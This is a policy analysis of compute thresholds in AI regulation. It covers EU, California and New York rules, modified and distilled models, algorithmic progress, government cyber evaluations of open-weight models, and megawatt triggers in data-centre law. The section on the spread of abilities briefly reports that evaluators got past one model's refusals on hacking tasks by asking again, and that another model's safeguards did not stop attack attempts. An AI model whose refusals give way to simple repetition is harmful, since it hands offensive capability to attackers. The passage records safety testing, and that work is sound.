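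Erben and colleagues support counting operations equally at every precision because, for the same number of operations, higher precision improves a model only slightly. The number format still affects the hardware calculation, since a developer that trained with 8-bit numbers but entered the chip's 16-bit peak speed would report half the true total. Their argument about BitNet, an experimental design that replaces most multiplications with additions, is less convincing. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16, but they derive this from energy savings, and under equal counting an addition is still an operation even if it uses less energy.

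The state definitions make no distinction by precision either, so the plainest reading gives the same result as the EU rule.

### Who is responsible for a modified model

Many companies begin with another firm's model and train it further. In the EU, a company that does this becomes responsible for the new version, as its "provider", if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a change as significant if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

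For the model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, a third is 3.2 × 10^25. A company that fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^25 would normally not become its provider, while one that used 3.5 × 10^25 would. Because the original is a model with systemic risk, the European Commission would presume that the new version is one too, and the second company would have to notify the Commission and manage the systemic risks. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the modifier of an ordinary general-purpose model only has to document its own changes and the new training data.

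The threshold is relative because training on the same additional data takes more compute with a larger model. A modifier that does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. If the original developer in the example did not disclose the figure and the modifier had to use this fallback, the modifier's limit would be about a tenth of what it would otherwise be. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, it may be unclear which of them is the modifier, and the Commission looks in particular at who controls the weights.

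When it published the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to pass the one-third mark. The rule of thumb also leaves a gap just below 10^25 operations. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total passes the EU threshold, but the second company has used less than a third of the original amount. Under the rule of thumb, neither company would be responsible for a model above the threshold, although the Commission could still consider how much the model's abilities had changed.

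SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have explicitly covered a model made by fine-tuning an already covered one with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The laws that California and New York have enacted contain no such provision. Both count the computing that a developer has used or intends to use, so the most natural reading is that a company must itself use enough to meet the threshold. On that reading, a company that lightly fine-tunes another firm's frontier model is not covered.

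This reading can leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose one company releases the weights of a model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and a second company trains it further with 10^25 more. The new version's total is 1.06 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations itself. A regulator could argue that the second company's total should include the original training, but then companies that did very little training would count as frontier developers.

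### The burden on developers

The arithmetic takes little effort, and companies that spend heavily on computing already track chips, hours and utilisation to control their costs. Most of the work is keeping records that someone else could check. Erben and colleagues would ask for cluster specifications, utilisation, training time, the model's architecture and the reasoning behind the estimate. They would accept averages and advise against demanding a log for every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips a piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes.

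They also suggested that developers need not track minor activities in detail if together these make up less than 20% of the total. That would spare developers much bookkeeping and make little difference for a model far from a threshold, but it could determine whether a model close to one is counted as crossing it. In the worked example, the reinforcement learning that takes the model past 10^26 accounts for about 9% of the total.

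The state laws require less paperwork but leave more for lawyers to interpret. Nelson Mullins' guide *California SB 53* advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative computation for each. A company whose largest model used 10^24 operations needs only a rough estimate. A company at 9 × 10^25 has to decide, without official guidance, how to treat synthetic data and merged models. If it modified another developer's model, it may not have the figures it needs.

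### What an outsider can verify

A developer might underreport its training compute or not declare a training run at all. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document the computation used in training and provide it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights public, are exempt from this duty unless the model has systemic risk. This exemption removes a useful record for open models that developers say are just below the threshold.

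Outsiders can check even less under New York's law, because the transparency report it requires need not state a model's training compute. A company that wrongly concludes its model is below 10^26 publishes no report under the act, and outsiders may have no reason to question that conclusion.

If regulators can obtain the inputs, they can compare the hardware estimate with the model-based one. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. This would expose only gross errors, since honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations but reported 9 × 10^25 would be understating its total by a factor of about 1.7, which is within that range. A developer could also falsify both sets of inputs so that the two estimates agreed.

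Cloud companies' billing records are better evidence because they come from someone other than the developer, but they set only an upper limit on the size of a run. They are less independent when the two companies belong to the same group. A determined developer could also divide its work among several suppliers. The EU would have trouble obtaining the records because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues raise the possibility that developers could voluntarily ask their suppliers for the data to prove compliance.

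Finding an undeclared run is harder still. Governments could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers or keep a register of large clusters, but owning a cluster shows only that a company could have done a large run. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute might also deserve a closer look, though its developer may have found a more efficient way to train it. Researchers have proposed chips that log their own activity for inspectors, but Erben and colleagues note that the necessary technology was not yet available in 2025. Employees can reveal what outside measurements miss, and the AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

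## How well training compute tracks dangerous capability

An accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if models with higher counts tend to be more dangerous. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that they do, and Pistillo and colleagues, in a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, made much the same case a year later. Their argument has four premises:

1. More training compute gives a model more general capability.
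2. More capable models carry a greater risk of large-scale harm.
3. A developer knows how much compute a model will take before releasing it, and usually before training it.
4. A developer that cuts its compute to escape the law ends up with a weaker model.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the argument fairly well for models built at the same time with the same methods. The support is much weaker when the models were built a year or more apart, or when one was trained on the other's outputs.

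### Compute and general capability

The first premise comes from scaling laws, which researchers found by training many models of different sizes. As compute grows along with data and parameter count, a model's loss (the error in its predictions) falls along a smooth curve. But legislators care about what a model can do, and compute predicts that less reliably than it predicts loss. Pistillo and colleagues describe occasional surprising leaps in ability as compute rises. Heim and Koessler mention tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones, although performance on some of these tasks improved again in even larger models.

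Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put numbers on the relationship. Models from different years have seldom taken the same tests, because most benchmarks become too easy within months or a few years. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and the research group Epoch AI, therefore combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale. On it the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then fitted the equation

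capability = k × ln(training compute) + b,

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share a training recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Ten times as much compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

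More compute therefore raises capability when methods stay the same. But b also rose by about 0.30 units a year among the leading models, so a year of better methods added roughly three-quarters as much capability as a tenfold increase in compute. A fixed compute threshold doesn't account for these better methods.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

The same two figures show how quickly the compute needed for a given ability falls. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so each year developers need about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is rough. Their three Llama generations gave quite different values of k, and the resulting range runs from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement a year.

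Other estimates vary just as widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of about three- or fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, including gains from training after the original run, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least compute so far. It found that the compute needed fell 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on how one averages across levels.

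The table applies four of these rates to an ability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Yearly fall | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 10-fold | 10^25 | 10^24 | 12 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Even at the slowest rate, an ability that begins at the American threshold reaches the European one in about two years.

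Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models to isolate the effect of better methods. MIRI asked how little compute anyone would need to match an existing model by any method, which is closer to what a regulator worried about the spread of a dangerous ability needs to know. MIRI's measurement is also noisier. Epoch AI points out that fitting a line to a handful of record-setting models has sometimes produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year, and that progress looks faster than it is when developers train for the benchmarks.

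One experimental study gives some support to compute thresholds. An earlier estimate put the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing modern improvements from small language models one at a time. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature for less than another tenfold. They attribute most of the rest to changes whose benefits grow with compute, above all the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If that is right, developers with big clusters have gained most from better methods, and small developers have gained much less than the headline rates imply.

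However, the experiments used at most about 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated from them to 10^23, still a thousandth of the American threshold. The experiments also left out better training data and most later training. Epoch AI suspects that better data, much of it now written by other models, explains most of the recent savings in training compute. Small developers can benefit from good data as readily as large ones.

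### Cyber capability below the threshold

The second premise, that capability brings risk, is hard to dispute as a general claim, but the relationship is hard to quantify. Heim and Koessler accept that the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, and how well institutions cope with an attack. General benchmarks don't measure any of these factors. Tests of hacking skill are more closely related to the harms covered by the state laws, and government institutes ran several such tests in 2026.

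*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares closed models, which are available only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, V4-Pro did worse than a Claude model that was weaker than Opus 4.5 and had come out seven months before V4-Pro. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four months behind the leading closed models on the short tasks and nearly seven months behind on the network attack. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months. The US Center for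 AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), likewise found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of a closed model from four months earlier.

These evaluations compare models by release date, and none plots hacking skill against training compute. DeepSeek has published enough, however, to allow a rough estimate of the compute used to train V4-Pro. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model uses 49 billion parameters for each token. At roughly six operations per parameter per token, it would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, more than the roughly 300 trillion in one estimate of the world's whole stock of text. If it trained on 45 trillion tokens, as a later DeepSeek model did, its original run took about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, slightly above the EU threshold and about an eighth of the American one. V4-Pro, which had the hacking skills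 of a leading closed model from five months earlier, was therefore very probably outside all three state definitions.

The later model used still less compute. DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 16 billion active parameters and 45 trillion tokens, which comes to about 4.3 × 10^24 operations before any reinforcement learning. That is under half the EU threshold and about 4% of the American one. DeepSeek reports that the model was comparable to V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding before later training, and that the finished version can match closed frontier models on most benchmarks but still trails them on scientific tasks that demand expert knowledge. That gap matters a good deal for the state laws because they address expert-level help with weapons.

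*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a similar gap on difficult hacking tasks between Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the best closed models. UK AISI and CAISI gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser and asked for working attacks. The best closed models gained the ability to run arbitrary code in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best closed models.

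Average scores can understate the danger a model poses, because a criminal who can keep trying needs only one success. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven. The simulation had no active defenders, however, and on a real network the failed attempts might alert somebody.

AISI warns against using its results to draw conclusions about anything other than cyber skills. The results don't show how quickly the ability to help with biological weapons is spreading to models trained with less compute.

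### What distillation preserves

The fourth premise holds only if a developer keeps the same methods. But developers can improve their methods or gain capability from models that others have already trained. *Beyond Training* (2026) credits earlier researchers with identifying several ways to stay below a threshold, including fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models and enlarging a trained model. Distillation is probably the best documented of these methods.

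Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites a family of models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The smaller models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. AIME and MATH test mathematics, and GPQA tests graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
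| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept 86% of R1's score on MATH but less than half its score on the science questions, where guessing earns about 25%. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI's "mini" models often do worse than their larger versions on tasks that require recalling many facts. Distillation may therefore transfer a way of reasoning more easily than expert knowledge, though a single family of models is weak evidence.

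Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for the extra training. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that works out at 7.7 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the American threshold, on top of whatever compute Alibaba had used to train the original Qwen model.

Overall, Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer match a stronger model's broad abilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. It expects much larger savings for a narrow ability. This is a problem for the fourth premise because the harms in the state laws come from particular skills, and someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need a model with broad abilities.

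A distilled model needs a teacher model that someone has already trained. If the teacher is above the threshold, the law already covers its developer, who can try to stop others from copying it, though this is difficult in practice. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens that way, 25 times as many as the R1 example needed.

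### New York's distillation clause

New York's original RAISE Act tried to address this problem by covering models distilled from frontier models if the computing cost more than $5 million. At the price Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, about $7 million for 10^25 operations, $5 million would have bought roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. The clause could therefore cover models trained with far less compute than the main threshold of 10^26.

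The clause affected outsiders less than this suggests. The extra training in the R1 example would have cost around $500 at the same price, so such a model could pass $5 million only if the cost of the original Qwen model counted too. R1 was also far too small to be a frontier model, so nothing distilled from it would have qualified. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the law's duties fell on "large developers", meaning those that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A start-up that copied a leading model for $6 million would have had no duties under the law. In practice the clause would mostly have covered the smaller models that big developers distil from their own large ones.

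The March 2026 amendment deleted the clause on distilled models, though there were good reasons to keep it. Distillation is the cheapest known way to produce a capable model with training compute below a threshold, and a developer's smaller model may retain enough of the larger one's skills to need its own assessment. The clause also treated a model's origin as evidence of its capability, which training compute alone cannot provide.

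The arguments for deletion were partly practical. Text from leading models is now all over the internet, so a developer may train on it without knowing, and a regulator would struggle to say when ordinary training becomes distillation. A $5 million limit also covers less work as computing gets cheaper. A developer that distils its own frontier model must already assess that model, which is usually more capable than the distilled one. There were also political reasons to keep state laws uniform. A&O Shearman notes that a White House order of December 11, 2025 had criticised the growing patchwork of state AI laws, and that New York's governor was using California's law as her framework.

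The amendment probably removed less protection than it seems to, because the old clause did not bind outsiders who copy a model. Covering them would have required a different definition of "developer" as well as a definition of distillation.

### Reinforcement learning and inference

Caputo (2025) challenged the first premise in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. Writing in January 2025, he argued that nearly every major law on advanced AI assumed that ability would keep coming from larger pretraining runs, the initial training on huge amounts of text. Leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest big runs, good text was running short, and developers were turning to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. He warned that if progress continued this way, the laws would become less effective just as new risks appeared.

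He was right about the direction. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. On their scale, o1-mini, the smaller version of OpenAI's first reasoning model, scores 2.16, slightly above the 2.09 of GPT-4.5, a later model without reasoning training.

The EU and the three states all count the compute used for reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. On those figures, a model pretrained with 10^25 operations could perform like one pretrained with 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly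 in ability, depending on how their developers divided it between pretraining and later training.

Training-compute thresholds don't count inference compute, the operations used to run a finished model. According to *Beyond Training*, no existing regime with such a threshold imposes a duty based on inference compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below a threshold might become as powerful as one above it if its users let it compute for long enough. The essay's main caveat is that many techniques reach a plateau, after which more compute brings no further gain. It reproduces results that had not plateaued after a 10,000-fold increase in inference compute. In AISI's network simulation, by contrast, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, despite a budget of 100 million tokens.

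A budget of that size takes far less compute than a training run. At two operations per active parameter per token, V4-Pro would use about 10^19 operations to process 100 million tokens, so it would take ten million such runs to reach 10^26. AISI put the cost of one such run at $1.19 at DeepSeek's advertised prices, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5. This weakens the third premise, because even a developer that knows its training total before release cannot know how much compute users will use afterwards, or for what.

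Adding inference to the total would not work well, because a harmless chatbot with enough users would eventually pass any threshold, while a dangerous model that one group ran in private might never do so. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* instead suggests covering models with more than 10^26 operations of pretraining, and also those above a lower threshold, such as 10^24, whose later training lets them benefit from heavy use of inference. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would probably meet the second condition, as would many other reasoning models, including some from fairly small developers. Regulators would have to decide how much benefit is enough.

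### Whether a filter has to catch every dangerous model

Critics have cited these weaknesses to argue against using compute thresholds at all. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler concede that the proxy is crude but reply that she overlooks its use as a first filter.

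*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that there is no strong technical basis for the 10^26 threshold. Federal officials chose that figure in 2023, when no model on the market had reached it. The paper also objects that models with identical capabilities can face different rules, and V4-Pro is a fair example. It recommends that Congress have CAISI write a definition based on the relevant capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would track danger more closely, but it would bring back the testing difficulties that led legislators to use a proxy.

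The best reply to the critics is that a compute threshold only needs to give early warning of new dangers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, from late 2024, focuses on dangers that no model yet poses but one may soon. It argues that these should appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because the leading companies also adopt better methods and apply them on a larger scale. Regulators could set a threshold just above the current generation, test every model that crosses it, and raise the threshold if they find nothing alarming. On this view, it hardly matters that a model trained with less compute acquires the same ability a year later, because regulators would already have been warned.

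Much of the 2026 evidence suggests that the companies with the most compute still reach new abilities first. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability in April 2026, from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It has always found the most capable model to be a closed one. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. None of this shows how much compute any particular model was trained with.

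OpenAI's o1 is a troubling exception. It was the first reasoning model and so began the shift that Caputo described. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively, that training it took 4 × 10^25 operations, assuming that OpenAI built it from GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. If that is about right, o1 would have exceeded the EU threshold but not the American one. A compute threshold can reliably identify the first model with a new ability only if such abilities come from scale, and o1's reasoning ability came largely from a new method.

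Raising the threshold after a reassuring round of tests makes the problem worse. With methods improving sixfold a year, a model trained with 10^26 operations two years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10^27 today, so the earlier tests would offer little assurance about it.

### After the ability spreads

Transformer deliberately leaves aside what to do once dangerous abilities reach smaller models, which happens quickly in cyber security. AISI describes the lag of four to seven months as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to strengthen their systems before similar abilities are available without the same safeguards. The first developer's duties give the public some warning, but they do not pass to whoever builds the next model with the same abilities. If that model was trained with less than 10^26 operations, the three state laws impose no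 duties for it.

The later models may even be more dangerous. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. Once the weights are public, users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. When V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks at all. A compute filter therefore works better for models whose developers still have some control over them than for open models trained with little compute.

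Lowering the threshold would bring some of these models back under the law, but only for a while. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a threshold has to keep falling as dangerous models take less compute to train. Eventually developers could train them on small clusters that no one monitors, and regulation by compute would become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train one.

*Small models, big threats* (2026) finds that limits on access to computing low enough to stop attacks with small models would also disrupt ordinary work such as spam detection, call transcription and protein research. The computing used for one academic biomedical experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content. A law that covers only foundation models would spare most of that work, since a spam filter is not a general-purpose model, but it would still cover universities and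 small companies that train modest general-purpose models. It also would not stop someone who downloads and runs a finished model, because that person does no training that could trigger the law.

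## Data centre size in law: megawatts, computing capacity and site boundaries

A law can also regulate the data centre in which a company trains or runs its models. Legislators can measure a data centre's size by its electrical power, in megawatts, or by the theoretical speed of its computers, in FLOP/s. Either way, they also have to decide what counts as one site, because an operator could otherwise avoid the threshold by splitting its machines between neighbouring buildings.

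Two federal orders, both since revoked, linked data centres to the safety of AI models, and neither used megawatts. The laws that use megawatts mostly concern the electricity grid.

### The cluster test in Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 had a reporting duty for large computing clusters as well as one for large models. The White House text directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if it met three conditions:

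- its machines were physically together in a single data centre;
- networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them;
- their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10^20 operations per second.

The cluster in the earlier worked example, with 100,000 chips that each have a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, is exactly at this speed. At 40% utilisation it runs at 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but the order counted the theoretical maximum, so the owner would have had to report the cluster even if the chips stood idle. At full speed the cluster would reach 10^26 operations, the order's threshold for models, in under 12 days. A cluster a tenth of the size could reach the same total in about ten months at 40% utilisation, and its owner would not have had to report the cluster.

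The order did not specify a number format, so an owner who counted a chip's 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed would have reached the threshold with about half as many chips.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to implement these duties (Federal Register, 2024). American companies and individuals would have had to notify the department every quarter of clusters they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. The proposal raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that a cluster be in a single data centre. When calculating computing capacity, owners were to count a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations and ignore "sparsity", a technique that raises a chip's advertised speed by skipping some of the arithmetic.

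The owner would have had 30 days after a notification to answer the department's questions, which had to cover model training, the security of weights and the results of red-team tests. A company could have faced questions about model safety because of the computers it owned. Commerce estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the model and cluster thresholds, and that new respondents would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the survey. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule before President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

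### Model evaluations on federal land

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed another order on data centres. Order 14141, the White House's *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal land that companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers". In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership*, Biden (2025) listed AI safety among the order's aims, along with competitiveness, national security and clean energy.

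The order defined a frontier AI data centre as one capable of developing, within a reasonable time, a model that roughly matched or surpassed the state of the art in performance or in the computation used. Because the definition has no fixed number, it keeps pace with progress, but a company cannot check by measurement or calculation whether a facility meets it. This uncertainty mattered less than it would in a general law, because companies had to apply for the leases and officials chose among them, so a company did not risk breaking the law by misjudging its facility.

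Under the lease terms, the two departments were to require companies that owned or operated these data centres to sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then part of the Commerce Department. The companies would have had to help with research and evaluations to assess risks to national security and other significant risks from any model developed, modified, run or stored at the site. They would also have had to follow security standards for model weights. The order set no consequence for a model that did badly in an evaluation. A company that built the same data centre on private land would not have had to meet any of these requirements.

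President Trump revoked Order 14141 on July 23, 2025, about three weeks after the deadline for working out the lease terms. In the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the order's "pages of DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] and climate requirements".

The replacement, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), does use megawatts. It defines a data centre project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work such as training and inference. Projects above that size qualify for financial support, faster permits and access to federal land, as do some others, including those whose sponsor has committed at least $500 million. These benefits give developers good reason to exceed the threshold. The order imposes no duty to test models.

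### Megawatts in energy law

Texas passed Senate Bill 6 in 2025 to protect its grid. The Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) reports that the state's grid operator, ERCOT, expected demand to grow by 130 to 150 gigawatts by 2030. Peak demand in 2024 was 86 gigawatts. According to an analysis published by the Texas Legislature, the new connection standards apply to customers who request a new or larger connection if the total load at a single site would exceed 75 megawatts. The state's utility commission can lower that threshold.

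These customers must contribute to the cost of the grid, and Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* describes rules for managing their demand in an emergency. Pillsbury (2025) also notes closer oversight of "behind-the-meter" supply, which reaches a customer without passing through the utility's meter. The rules apply regardless of how the customer uses the electricity, and Balch & Bingham's *Texas SB 6 Overhauls Rules for Large Energy Loads in ERCOT* (2025) lists cryptocurrency mines and factories alongside data centres.

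The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power, a 150th of the Texas threshold, to report each year on matters such as energy use, water use and waste heat. Installed IT power covers the computing equipment but not the cooling.

Virginia's 2026 budget taxes the electricity data centres use instead of basing a duty on their capacity. ARLnow reports that data centres have paid $0.011 per kilowatt-hour since July 1. A site drawing a steady 25 MW would use 18 million kilowatt-hours in a 30-day month and owe $198,000.

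Many other states were considering bills. Caltech's *State Legislative Proposals on Reporting on the Water Use of Data Centers* (2026) covers proposals from 15 states as of March 15, 2026. One in California would require monthly energy and water reports from data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT capacity, the same threshold as in the EU. One in Colorado would require operators of new data centres with a peak load above 30 megawatts to match their electricity use with renewable power from 2031 and to sign contracts of at least 15 years to help pay for the grid.

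The strictest of the energy bills in Congress is the Senate's *Guaranteeing Rate Insulation from Data Centers Act* (2026), or GRID Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. It would require private data centres with a "power demand" of 20 MW or more to get all their energy, including backup, from sources off the grid. Existing sites could stay connected for up to ten years if they obtained a yearly certificate that they were not raising other customers' rates. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, so one day's violation would cost at least as much as the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's frontier AI law.

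Another bill before the U.S. Congress, from Senator Dick Durbin, would require annual energy and water reports for data centres with a peak demand of at least 25 MW. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a federal tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than 1 MW of power capacity, which her office expects to raise about $1.76 billion a year, according to Techstrong IT.

### Rated capacity and actual load

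These texts use several different quantities, all measured in megawatts. Suppose a new data centre can draw at most 30 MW. It has 22 MW of computing equipment installed but is still filling up with customers. In the first year, its highest draw is 19 MW and its average draw is 15 MW.

| Quantity | Example site | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Installed IT power (EU, 500 kW) | 22 MW | Covered |
| Peak demand (Durbin bill, 25 MW) | 19 MW | Not covered |
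| "Power demand" (GRID Act, 20 MW) | 30 MW or 19 MW | Depends on the meaning |
| Electricity used (Virginia tax) | 15 MW on average | About $119,000 a month |

The GRID Act does not define "power demand", which could mean rated capacity or the highest actual draw. If an operator's rated capacity is above the Act's threshold but its highest draw is below it, the operator has to disconnect from the grid or seek a certificate under the first reading and has no duty under the second. With penalties of $1 million a day, both sides would have reason to litigate.

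An operator knows a site's rated capacity before it opens, and outsiders can check it in utility contracts and building plans. But a threshold based on it also covers half-empty buildings. Actual load reflects what the site is doing, but nobody knows it until the site has run for a while, and an operator close to the threshold could keep its peak down by moving work to quieter hours or to another building. A tax on each kilowatt-hour leaves less to gain from such adjustments because the amount owed changes gradually, with no threshold to stay under.

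### Whether a megawatt trigger carries a safety duty

Laws in Texas, the EU and Virginia use a data centre's power or electricity use to determine duties on grid connection, energy reporting and tax. None of them requires the operator to test a model, secure its weights or tell anyone what its customers are training.

Electricity laws can use megawatts as a direct measure of a data centre's demand on the grid. A site that draws 75 MW places the same demand on the grid whether its computers train a frontier model or mine cryptocurrency. For a law on model safety, that figure is only indirect evidence of what the computers are doing.

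| Measure | Status | Trigger | Duty concerning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | 10^20 operations per second | None from the cluster report itself; Commerce's proposed rule added questions about models |
| Order 14141 | Revoked July 2025 | Ability to develop a state-of-the-art model, on leased federal land | Help with evaluations |
| Order 14318 | Replaced Order 14141 | Over 100 MW of new AI load | None |
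| Texas SB 6 | Enacted | 75 MW at one site | None |
| EU directive | Enacted | 500 kW of installed IT power | None |
| Virginia budget | Enacted | Electricity used | None |

The only exceptions in the table are the two revoked orders, which used computing speed and computing ability. Many state bills were pending in March 2026, so a legislature may since have enacted an exception that uses megawatts, which would depart from the approach of all three enacted laws above.

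### Where one site ends

It makes sense for a grid law to count each site separately, because two 70 MW data centres in different parts of Texas strain different power lines. An operator that builds both has not necessarily evaded the 75 MW threshold. However, a model's capabilities do not depend on whether its developer trained it at one site or two.

The single-data-centre condition in Order 14110 was therefore a weakness. If a company put 60,000 chips in each of two buildings, at 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, each building would have a speed of 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Neither would reach 10^20 FLOP/s, but together they would exceed it by a fifth. The order's separate rule on foreign customers of cloud companies had the same weakness, because it applied only to training on a cluster that met all three conditions. Harned warned in his article on compute thresholds that new methods of training across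 separate sites might let developers avoid such tests. He noted that SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, used the same speeds but did not require the machines to be in one data centre.

Commerce's proposed rule would have counted the two buildings together if a link of more than 300 gigabits per second joined them. The company could have stayed below the threshold by installing a slower link. It might still have been able to train one model across both buildings, because some of the training methods Harned described are designed for slower connections.

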